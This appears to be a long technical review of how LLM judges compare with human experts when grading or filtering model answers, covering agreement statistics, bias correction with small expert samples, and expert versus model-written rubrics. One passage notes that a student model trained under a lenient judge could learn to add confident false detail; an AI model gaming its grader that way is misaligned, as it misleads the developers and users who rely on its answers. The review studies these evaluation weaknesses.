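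The standard of comparison can matter even more than the task. In one of the reviewed studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreement with at least one expert is close to meaningless when experts often disagree, because a judge can score well by guessing. Suppose three experts answer yes or no and are unanimous on half of the questions. A judge that tosses a coin will match at least one expert on all of the split questions and half of the unanimous ones, or 75% overall, but will match the majority only 50% of the time.

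In another result from the review, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.78. On concepts that the researchers had altered, kappa fell to 0.24. A judge that filters training data has to recognise faulty items, so a high kappa on ordinary ones isn't enough.

Some studies report correlations between scores instead, and the review found values from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A correlation shows whether the judge and the expert rank the answers similarly. If a judge scores every answer one point higher than the expert, the correlation is perfect even though the two never give the same score.

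A model's agreement with specialists also varies from task to task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. On two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with one another (82% versus 77%, and 91% versus 88%). On a third, a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68%, about the same rate as physicians with one another. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks.

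Agreement also varies between criteria within a task. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining judges helped little, as expected if their errors are correlated. *AI Consilium* concludes that developers should validate a judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that recognises a complete answer may still miss an unsafe one.

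### What judges miss in Polish medical exams

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at where judge and expert differ. The researchers removed the answer options from exam questions and had four models answer in their own words. Six medical experts marked the answers right or wrong. Both the experts and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were given the official answer. The researchers dropped questions that the experts considered unclear or outdated, and excluded one expert whose verdicts differed from the others' on shared control questions.

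On the remaining 743 answers, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.649. Among the five remaining experts it was 0.921, though this figure comes from only 15 control questions. The experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers and the judge accepted 270. These totals and the kappa together imply roughly the following breakdown:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepted | 187 | 33 |
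| Expert rejected | 83 | 440 |

The judge and the expert agreed on about 84% of the answers, slightly above the median in the healthcare review. Most of the agreement came from answers that both rejected, because the four models were often wrong. An expert had rejected about 31% of the answers that the judge accepted. If a developer used this judge to select correct answers for a training set, nearly a third of them would be wrong by the experts' standard.

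To find out why, a senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which one expert had contradicted seven judges that all gave the same verdict. The seven included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In three cases, the official answer no longer matched current medical knowledge. The physician sorted the other 71 by features that might explain the disagreement, and some answers had several. The most common were:

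| Feature of the answer | Cases | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a valid reading of the question that the official answer doesn't cover | 20 | Accepted 19 |
| Has an error in extra material beyond the expected answer | 14 | Rejected all 14 |
| Uses a medical term that doesn't exist | 14 | Rejected 12 |
| Is less specific than the official answer | 12 | Accepted 8 |
| Misspells a medical term | 10 | Rejected 9 |

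The judges gave the opposite verdict in every case. They seem to have looked for the official answer in the text and paid little attention to the rest. If a model named the right disease but added a false statement about its treatment, the judges accepted the answer. They also rejected reasonable answers that the exam writers had not anticipated. This second pattern may be less common than the table suggests, because 13 of the 20 cases came from the expert whom the researchers had excluded.

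All seven judges agreed in these 74 cases, so a larger panel would not have helped. The judges came from only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the earlier evidence on correlated errors gives little reason to expect that adding judges from a third developer would have changed much.

A student that trains with such a judge could learn to add confident but false detail, because the judge rarely penalises it.

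### A judge for materials recipes

Outside medicine, researchers have compared model judges with specialists much less often. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, had two models write recipes for making materials, with ingredients, equipment and steps. Eight raters scored 20 recipes from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, which took an average of 23 minutes per recipe. Four judge models scored the same recipes.

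The correlation between a judge's overall scores and the average of all eight raters was between 0.45 and 0.75. For the three raters who felt most confident, it was between 0.61 and 0.80. Simple measures of shared wording did worse, with correlations near zero or below.

The paper calls the judge "expert-level", but the raters were master's students or graduates, and PhD candidates. The three most confident raters were all master's students, and the PhD candidates were in the least confident group. The choice of raters also changed which judge looked best. The August version of GPT-4o had the highest correlation with the three most confident raters (0.80, against 0.63 for the November version), while the November version had the highest with all eight (0.75, against 0.61). With 20 recipes, the true correlation behind a measured 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92, so neither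 version is clearly better.

The November version's scores for feasibility, meaning whether a laboratory could carry out a recipe, had no correlation with the eight raters' scores (−0.04). This is unsurprising, because the raters' own scores were inconsistent. But the three confident raters agreed fairly well about feasibility, and the judge's correlation with them was also −0.04, so disagreement among experts can't explain the whole failure. Feasibility may be the criterion that matters most to a chemist who wants to use the recipe, and a good correlation on the overall score would hide the problem.

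### What the judge can see

A judge given only an answer must rely on its own knowledge to find mistakes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures how much it helps to also show the judge the source that the answer should follow. The paper's datasets are general rather than specialist, but they include many texts in which people have already marked the errors.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of correct items that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. On 1,100 claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the least expensive, but did far worse without the source than the least expensive did with it.

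Reference answers helped only on some tasks. The next table compares one judge's performance on news summaries and on factual questions with a single right answer.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference answer | 0.618 | 0.903 |

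A reference makes the judge's task easy when a factual question has one right answer. But a news article can be summarized well in many ways, so a sentence can be faithful to the article and still be missing from the reference summary. The judge tends to flag such sentences as unsupported, and did so even when it could check the article. The Polish judges may have rejected valid answers for the same reason, since a multiple-choice question can have several right answers once its options are removed.

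When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. For a long clinical guideline, a developer could therefore retrieve the relevant passages and show the judge only those. The passages must be relevant, because when Kumar and colleagues gave the judge an unrelated source, it raised about 70% more false alarms than with no source.

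Feedback from a judge that lacks necessary information can also make answers worse. In one experiment, models answered instructions containing requirements that a program could check, then revised their answers. The first answers met 84% of the requirements. Revised answers met 70% after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, and 87% when the researchers told the models to revise without any feedback. Most judges in real use have more information than this one, but feedback from a judge that saw the user's request without the specific requirements lowered the results nearly as much.

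The researchers, from the company Hosho, wrote down their predictions before most of the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set, so their theory of why judges fail has weak support. The finding that the source helps is much better supported, because the benefit appeared with all three judges and in all eleven parts of the collection of claims.

For the metformin question, a developer can give the judge the current drug label. A judge that learned only the 1994 rule might then detect that an answer contradicts the label.

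### Ranking, screening and certifying

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Student A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and student B answers 70. The judge accepts 78 of A's answers and 72 of B's, so the better student still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from ten points to six. Such a judge is good enough for comparing versions of a model or dropping the weakest of twenty candidates. Szymanski and colleagues recommend using a judge to drop the weakest candidates and having specialists compare the rest.

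The ranking is reliable only if the judge treats both students alike. If B learned from the model that is now the judge, the judge may accept 60% of B's wrong answers instead of 30%. B's score then rises to 81, and the worse student ranks first. Developers should check agreement with specialists separately for each student, or at least avoid judging a student with its own teacher.

The judge can also select answers for a specialist to read. It rejects 22 of A's answers, and a specialist who reads only those finds 14 of the 20 errors with less than a quarter of the work. This is a good use of the specialist's time if the aim is to improve a training set and some remaining errors are acceptable.

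High agreement does not justify treating every accepted answer as correct. Six of the 78 answers the judge accepts from A are wrong, and its verdicts don't identify them. If one question in a hundred concerns metformin and kidney function, a judge that follows the 1994 rule can agree with physicians on the other 99 and still approve the wrong advice. To certify that advice, developers need a specialist to read answers about patients near the kidney-function threshold. A judge given the current drug label could check more of these answers, once tests on deliberately altered answers show that it detects wrong thresholds.

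## What a small sample of expert labels can measure

A judge model that wrongly accepts many answers can still help estimate how often a student model is right, as long as experts score some of the answers. Developers can use the expert scores to estimate the judge's average error, then correct for it in the judge's average over a much larger set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this idea for any kind of model prediction in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and tried it on data from fields such as protein research and remote sensing. For a simple average, their formula is the same as the difference estimator, an older tool from survey statistics.

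### Correcting a judge's average

Suppose a judge scores N answers on its own, and both the judge and an expert score n further answers. The corrected average is:

judge's average on the N answers + mean of (expert − judge) on the n answers

Its variance is:

Var(judge) / N + Var(expert − judge) / n

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

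Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. On 200 further answers, it passes 88% and experts pass 70%. The judge is 18 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 90% − 18 points, or 72%. The precision of this estimate depends on the individual verdicts, which might look like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 136 | 4 |
| Expert fails | 40 | 20 |

The judge wrongly passes 20% of the answers and wrongly fails 2%, so the difference between expert and judge has a variance of 0.22 − 0.18², or about 0.188. Dividing by 200, adding the tiny contribution from the 10,000 answers and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Averaging the 200 expert verdicts alone would have given 3.2 points. The correction removes the judge's bias but saves almost no expert work.

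Without the correction, the judge's average would look precise, with a standard error of only 0.3 points. The developers would report a score between 89.4% and 90.6%, which is about 18 points too high.

Rearranging the same numbers shows why the judge adds so little. The corrected estimate can also be written as 70% + (90% − 88%), the experts' average plus the difference between the judge's two averages. The judge's scores only help indicate whether the 200 answers were typical. The judge passed 88% of them and 90% of the other 10,000, so the 200 were probably a little harder.

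A judge this unreliable deserves less weight. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a version that multiplies the 2-point difference by:

λ = Cov(expert, judge) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(judge)]

Here λ is about 0.59, the estimate is 71.2%, and the standard error falls to 2.9 points. Developers would need about 244 expert labels to get the same precision without a judge, so the 10,000 judge scores improve precision about as much as 44 more expert labels would.

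The method requires experts to score a random sample drawn from the same population as the other answers. The judge must also be independent of that sample. If developers use the 200 answers to improve the judge's prompt, the judge will probably do better on them than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. Any mistakes experts make will carry over into the corrected estimate.

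The more accurate the model judge, the more human labels it saves. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of the top four results of a product search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human-labelled queries alone. The model's verdicts cost $946, but 3,000 of them would have worked nearly as well for about a twentieth of the price. With more verdicts than that, the small human sample limits the precision.

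### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved a general limit on these savings. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels by more than half, however many answers the judge scores. For right-or-wrong scores, a judge can multiply the value of each expert label by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. Under the condition on accuracy, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed 2.

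To see where the limit comes from, suppose a student answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge scores 100 of the answers wrongly. At best, the judge catches all 100 of the student's errors but also rejects 100 correct answers, so half of its rejections are wrong and the factor is 1.8. If it misses 50 errors and rejects 50 correct answers, the factor is 1.25. If it accepts every answer, it agrees with the experts on 90% of them but saves no work.

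A judge can therefore agree with experts on most answers, and have exactly the right average, without reducing the number of expert labels developers need. If a student is right 95% of the time and a judge rejects 5% of its answers at random, the judge agrees with the experts on 90.5% of answers and has no bias. But its verdicts don't help identify which answers are wrong.

The proof assumes that experts label a random sample and that the method is unbiased, meaning right on average. The judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with the experts, and the proof also requires this to be at least 50% but no higher than the student's accuracy. Comparing the two accuracies is fair when judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. Dorner and colleagues also prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

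The limit is higher for better judges. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the student could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of 4. In practice the savings are usually well below the limit. In the worked example, the judge makes 22 mistakes per 100 answers and the student makes 30, so the limit is a factor of 2.7, but the actual factor is 1.2. In the researchers' tests on general knowledge questions with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B.

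Developers can get around the limit by making the judge's task easier than the student's. For example, they can show the judge the source that an answer should follow, as Kumar and colleagues did. This is likely to save more expert work than having the judge score another 10,000 answers without the source. Sampling experts' answers by category can also help, though in Dorner and colleagues' experiments the judge still rarely reduced the number of expert labels needed by more than half. Developers can also accept a small bias in exchange for more precision, as some methods from 2026 do.

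### Ruling out rare dangers

An interval of six points on either side of 72% is good enough for a rough score, but it is of little use for measuring a dangerous mistake that occurs in 1% of answers.

If a student makes such a mistake with probability p, the chance that n random answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3/n

An expert who reads 300 random answers and finds no dangerous ones can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of all the answers are dangerous. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 answers, again with no dangerous ones. If the expert finds one dangerous answer, the 1% limit requires a sample of about 470 instead of 300. The clinician who read 60 items for MeditronFO could have ruled out only rates above 5%, even if all 60 had been perfect.

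The rule covers only the dangers that the expert notices. If a hurried physician misses half of them, a clean sample of 300 rules out only rates above 2%, instead of above 1%.

Reading only the answers that a judge flags saves an expert time, but it doesn't show how many of the answers the judge accepted are dangerous. To show that fewer than 1% of those are dangerous, an expert has to read about 300 of them, chosen at random, and find none that are dangerous.

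### Blind spots in one subfield

A low overall error rate can hide a complete failure on one kind of case. Suppose one question in a thousand concerns a patient whom only the 1994 rule excludes from metformin, and the student gets every such question wrong. A random sample of 300 questions has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The expert could then correctly conclude that less than 1% of the student's answers contain this mistake, even though the student makes it for every such patient.

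Developers need to sample each subfield separately. A few questions per subfield are enough to find most systematic errors, because these errors make a model get many questions wrong. If a student model is wrong on at least half of the questions in a subfield, the chance that it answers five random questions correctly is at most about 3%. Checking a hundred subfields this way takes 500 questions, whereas ruling out a 1% error rate in each of them would take about 30,000.

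The subfields have to be narrow. Five questions about patients between the old and new limits will expose the metformin problem, which five random questions about diabetes would probably miss. Someone has to identify these subfields in advance, and a specialist who knows which guidelines have changed can do so. Because this sample contains a much larger share of rare cases than the clinic sees, developers who also want an overall error rate must multiply each subfield's error rate by its share of real questions and add up the results.

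Correcting for a judge's bias has the same weakness. A judge that follows the 1994 rule accepts all of the student's wrong answers about these patients. If developers subtract the 18 points they measured across all questions, the student's score in this subfield falls from 100% to 82%, but the true score is zero. They would need expert labels from the subfield to correct the judge there.

### Can the judge replace an expert?

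Developers may instead want to know whether a judge can replace an expert entirely. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a win for both. The judge beats an annotator if its win rate is significantly higher than that person's win rate minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points for experts and 10 for crowd workers. After an adjustment for running several tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

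With an allowance this large, a judge can pass despite doing slightly worse than the experts. Suppose that on 100 answers the judge agrees more closely with the other experts on 10, the left-out expert does so on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 85% and the expert 90%. If the 5-point gap is smaller than the allowance by a statistically significant margin, as it is here, the judge counts as beating this expert. An allowance this large may be acceptable for rating writing style, but dosage advice calls for a smaller one. Calderon and colleagues let users choose the allowance and set a stricter pass mark when mistakes could do serious harm.

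When nearly all items have the same correct label, a judge can pass the test without looking at them. If 99% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe will tie with the experts almost every time. The researchers offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, but a sample of 100 answers may contain only one unsafe answer, which is too few to test whether the judge can recognize them. Developers would have to add more unsafe answers to the sample.

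Results also vary within a task. In one of the ten datasets, trained students had rated photographs of skin lesions. All the models tested passed the test for colour-related features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, which are warning signs of melanoma. These models are now old, but the result supports the advice in *AI Consilium* to validate a judge separately for each criterion.

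Many projects can afford only one expert. Their developers recruit non-experts to label the same items and test whether the judge matches the expert more closely than the non-experts do. If the expert is a kidney specialist and the non-experts are three medical students, a pass would show that the judge is a better substitute for the specialist than the students are. It wouldn't show that the judge is good enough, and the test is easier to pass when the non-experts are weak. Any mistakes the expert makes also count as correct.

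### Wrong conclusions from model labels

A judge that labels most items correctly can still lead developers to wrong conclusions when they compare groups. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens in social science. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 labelling tasks that had human labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the human labels and once with each model's. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

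The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models did so about half the time. This figure gives equal weight to cases where the human labels showed a difference and cases where they didn't. Most of the errors were missed differences. Careful prompting hardly helped, since the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk.

With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false discoveries was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. But a small sample also misses many real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%.

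Corrections similar to prediction-powered inference reduced false discoveries to the intended level, but they increased the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. This is consistent with the worked example, because removing a judge's bias reveals how uncertain the result already was.

Comparing two student models is the same kind of problem as comparing the political parties. If one student gets 70% of answers right and the other 75%, and they answer different questions, experts need to score about 1,250 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if using a judge halves this number, experts still need to score more than 600 answers from each student. Fewer are usually enough if both students answer the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions then affects both.

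Developers can also mislead themselves by trying several judges. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false discovery for 94% of the hypotheses on which the human labels showed no difference, by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. A team that switches judges until its own model wins is doing the same thing, even if each choice seems reasonable. Committing to one judge and one prompt before seeing any scores prevents this.

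The study used political texts, tweets and similar material, and its models are no longer the best available, so a model used as a medical judge today may do better or worse.

### Getting more from the same number of labels

Several methods from 2026 try to use expert labels more efficiently. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects which items experts should label to estimate how closely a judge's scores correlate with theirs. Several other models first score every item. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which the judge's correlation with these models is closest to its value on the full set. Experts label only that subset.

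Compared with random selection, this reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. On a medical dataset, the researchers estimated a saving of up to $1,042. The method assumes that a subset representative of agreement between models is also representative of agreement between the judge and experts. If the models all share the 1994 rule, their scores won't distinguish the metformin questions from the others, so the method won't direct experts to them. The method measures only the judge's reliability, so developers still need a separate estimate of how good the student is.

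Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the student's failure rate by limiting how bad the judge can plausibly be. If the student fails on a share θ of questions, the share of answers that the judge rejects is:

θ · t + (1 − θ) · f

where t is the share of bad answers that it rejects and f is the share of good answers that it rejects. Knowing t and f would be enough to calculate θ, but a small expert sample pins them down only roughly. In the worked example, the judge caught 20 of 60 bad answers, so t is about 33%. The method turns such counts into a range, here about 27% to 41%, and finds the failure rate that best fits all the data while keeping t and f within their ranges.

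The ranges rule out implausible values, which makes the estimate more stable. They also bias the estimate when the true value lies outside them, which will sometimes happen because the researchers deliberately use fairly narrow ranges. In their tests, the mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to 30%, about the same improvement as adding 40% more expert labels. Like Metric Match, this version doesn't solve the problem of shared blind spots, because a judge can be very confident about an outdated rule.

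A third approach uses the labels to change the judge's verdicts. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark steps in mathematical solutions as sound or unsound. They compared its verdicts with human labels and told it how the two differed, for example that it had passed 83.1% of steps when humans had passed 91.3%. When it then graded new steps, the gap between its pass rate and the human one shrank from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points, and it wrongly rejected about half as many sound steps. Results were similar when the comparison used 1,000 human-labelled steps.

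Telling the judge only the overall gap worked as well as giving it a detailed list of its weaknesses. This suggests that the judge became less strict without getting better at distinguishing sound steps from unsound ones, as Murugaboopathy and colleagues also conclude. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, but a judge that passed every step would have scored 91.6%, because so few steps were unsound. The feedback can help a capable judge that is too strict, but it can't teach a judge a drug rule it doesn't know.

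*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of human labels to test which features explain the gap between judge and human scores. If length explains part of the gap, for example, developers can adjust the judge's scores for it. This works only for features that someone has thought to include.

### A corrected score leaves the training data unchanged

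Almost all the methods described here only correct a measurement. Suppose the 10,000 answers in the worked example are meant to train a student. The corrected estimate of 72% implies that about 2,800 of them are wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. If developers keep the 9,000 answers that the judge passed, about 2,000 of those will be wrong, because the experts rejected 40 of the 176 passed answers in their sample. Correcting the reported score from 90% to 72% doesn't change the effect of training on those 9,000 answers.

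The experts found 60 wrong answers in their sample of 200. Correcting them would fix only those 60, but if a specialist sorts them by cause, they can help developers find similar errors in the other 10,000 answers. If 15 of the 60 follow the same outdated guideline, developers can search for that guideline and correct or remove every answer that relies on it.

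## What expert rubrics, corrections and guidelines change

Few specialists have time to correct thousands of labels by hand. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had a model recalculate the labels of a medical dataset and had physicians check a small part of the new labels. They also trained one student model on the old labels and another on the new ones.

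The dataset, MedCalc-Bench, gives a model a patient's notes and asks for a standard medical score, such as the risk of bleeding. It covers 55 such calculations, with 10,053 training items and 1,047 test items. Models had done most of the original labelling. GPT-3.5 matched notes with suitable calculations, GPT-4 picked out the values each calculation needed, and programs did the arithmetic.

Every step produced errors. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a value that no patient could have. The program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice. GPT-3.5 paired a patient who had low blood sugar with a correction for high blood sugar.

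### Three rounds of checking

In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed every test label five times, using web search and the values and rules behind the label. The researchers flagged the 279 of 1,047 labels (26.6%) for which at least four of the five reviews found a clinically meaningful error. A physician picked seven of the flagged labels and agreed with the criticism of each.

In the second round, Gemini recalculated the scores from the notes without seeing the original labels. It could run code, and could answer "unknown" if the notes lacked something essential. It made five attempts at each item, and the researchers kept a result if at least four attempts agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. This produced new labels for 887 test items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 were "unknown", together 27.3% of the test set. The two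 rounds gave similar totals, but Gemini did both, so it may have made the same mistakes in both.

In the third round, three physicians from the research team recalculated 50 of the items on which the original and new labels disagreed most, with one physician per item. Their answers matched the new label on 37 items (74%, 95% confidence interval 60–84%) and the original label on 10 (20%, 11–33%).

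For the training experiment, Gemini relabelled about half of the training items, and 4,593 of them received a new label. Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on these items, one with the original labels and one with the new ones, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers that matched the label. Before training, both copies answered 28% of the physicians' 50 items correctly. Late in training, the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the copy with the original labels averaged 38.4%.

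The reported confidence interval for this difference is 10.6 to 16.6 points, which is too narrow for a test of 50 items. It reflects how much the scores varied between saved versions of the two students, but doesn't account for the chance involved in choosing those 50 items. The 13.5-point difference is only about seven items. On all 887 relabelled test items, the difference was 8.7 points (71.4% against 62.6%), but the answer key was Gemini's labels, which favours the student trained on them. On related medical tests, the advantage was about 1 point.

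### How much of the repair the physicians did

No physician checked any of the 4,593 labels that the better student trained on. The experiment therefore shows that a newer model with web search, code and the option of answering "unknown" can correct an older model's labels well enough to improve a student. No student was trained on physicians' corrections, so the study can't show how much more those would have helped.

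The physicians' 50 answers were still essential for determining whether GPT-4 or Gemini was usually wrong when they disagreed. Fifty were enough because the two sets of labels differed so much.

The physicians also disagreed with 13 of Gemini's 50 labels. When a disagreement came from a scoring rule that Gemini had misapplied throughout, the researchers corrected Gemini's other labels for the same calculation, but they don't report how many labels this changed.

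No physician reviewed the 601 test items on which Gemini's new label agreed with the original, so any errors the two models shared are still there. Some questions also have no single right answer. For example, the morphine equivalent of a methadone dose depends on whether the physician uses US guidance from before or after 2023.

Label errors also affected test scores. On the 887 relabelled items, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% when graded against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. The physicians' answers suggest that much of this increase is real, though the new labels also favour models that share Gemini's mistakes.

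### What expert criteria cost

A medical score is a single number, so it is easy to check against a correct label. Advice to a patient is harder to grade because it can be good in many ways. HealthBench, one of the tests used on MeditronFO's student models, covers 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and weighted them by importance. An answer's score is roughly the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

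Specific criteria make the judge's task easier because the physician has already decided which facts the answer should include. If a criterion requires the acetaminophen dose for a person who weighs 50 kg, the judge only has to look for that dose. If it requires all relevant clinical facts, the judge has to know what those facts are.

Expert rubrics take a long time to write. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 experts in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting wrote 80 difficult tasks without help from language models. Each expert spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, which included writing the question and 15 to 60 criteria, then grading three models' answers. With about 30 criteria per task, that is 20 to 40 minutes per criterion. Reviewers still marked 41% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

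In return, the grading became very consistent. When two more experts regraded 1,127 verdicts, agreement was 0.912 on a multi-rater version of kappa. The clinicians who compared whole answers for AutoMOOVE agreed far less, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The judge models were less reliable than the experts. The best one scored 79 out of 100 on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally.

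High agreement doesn't guarantee good criteria, though. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) left ProfBench's chemistry tasks out of its experiments because some criteria were vague and others inconsistent about how precise a number had to be.

### When models write the criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write grading criteria for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini to write them for about 20,000 science questions. The model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer and marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers against these criteria. The version that worked best overall had GPT-4o-mini read all the criteria and give each answer one score from 1 to 10.

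This student scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a student whose judge gave a score without any criteria. Both figures are relative gains.

A smaller experiment included criteria written by physicians. It used about 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and another 1,000 for testing.

| What the judge used to grade the student in training | Student's HealthBench score |
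|---|---|
| No criteria or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |

The model's criteria worked about as well as the physicians' when the model could see a reference answer. Without one, they worked no better than having the judge compare the student's answer with the reference directly. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest use of criteria clearly beat this direct comparison, but the difference in their table is only 0.3 points. GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and testing, so part of every gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly.

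Reference answers written by experts are also a form of expert input. A student that simply imitated expert answers scored only 20.4%. One reason may be that the physicians' answers in HealthBench often don't meet HealthBench's own criteria, as Tkachenko and colleagues found. A model can still use an imperfect answer to identify which facts matter, then write criteria that are more complete than the answer.

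Judge models make many more mistakes when they have to work out the criteria from the question alone than when people write the criteria for them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had judge models choose the better of two answers to 1,147 requests about coding, science, safety and everyday subjects. Each judge did this without criteria, with criteria it had written itself, and with criteria written by people who had seen only the request. The table shows how often four of the seven judges made the right choice.

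| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The paper's headline 27% gap between model-written and human criteria is a difference in percentage points. It ranged from 22 to 28 points across the seven judges. The gap was largest on safety, where one method using Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time with model-written criteria and 91% of the time with human ones.

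Having the models write more criteria or revise the ones they had didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with only two randomly chosen human criteria per request, far more often than with all of its own. With eight human criteria, it was right 85.3% of the time.

When writing criteria, the models tended to miss requirements that the request didn't state. One user asked for code that would convert any SQL query into a query for the database system MongoDB. The human criteria required the answer to admit that no program can cover every case. The model's criteria instead required particular software libraries that the user hadn't asked for, so an answer that falsely promised to convert every query scored higher than one that admitted the limit. The best of five methods for writing criteria found 54% of the human criteria, and it started from broad categories that people had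 chosen.

The researchers picked difficult pairs, such as ones in which the worse answer was longer or more confident. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. The requests were also general, so the results don't show how much a kidney specialist's criteria would add on a question about metformin. But unstated requirements are common in medicine. For example, a patient who asks about metformin may not know that the answer depends on kidney function.

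A model that writes both the criteria and the reference answers for a test can also end up grading itself. Wang and colleagues point to DeepResearch-Bench, an earlier test for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored more than 97% on it, by far the best result. It may also have been the best model, but the score can't show this because it measures how closely an answer follows Gemini's own idea of a good one. ProfBench uses only human criteria, so it doesn't directly compare them with criteria written by a model.

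### Editing answers to compare two rubrics

Developers often check a model-written rubric by comparing it with an expert one. Dhole and Agichtein ran several such checks on RubricRAG, their system that uses rubrics for similar questions to help write new criteria. In one, a model rates how similar the criteria are in meaning to the expert's. Another tests whether the rubric gives a higher score to a physician's answer than to a deliberately poor one.

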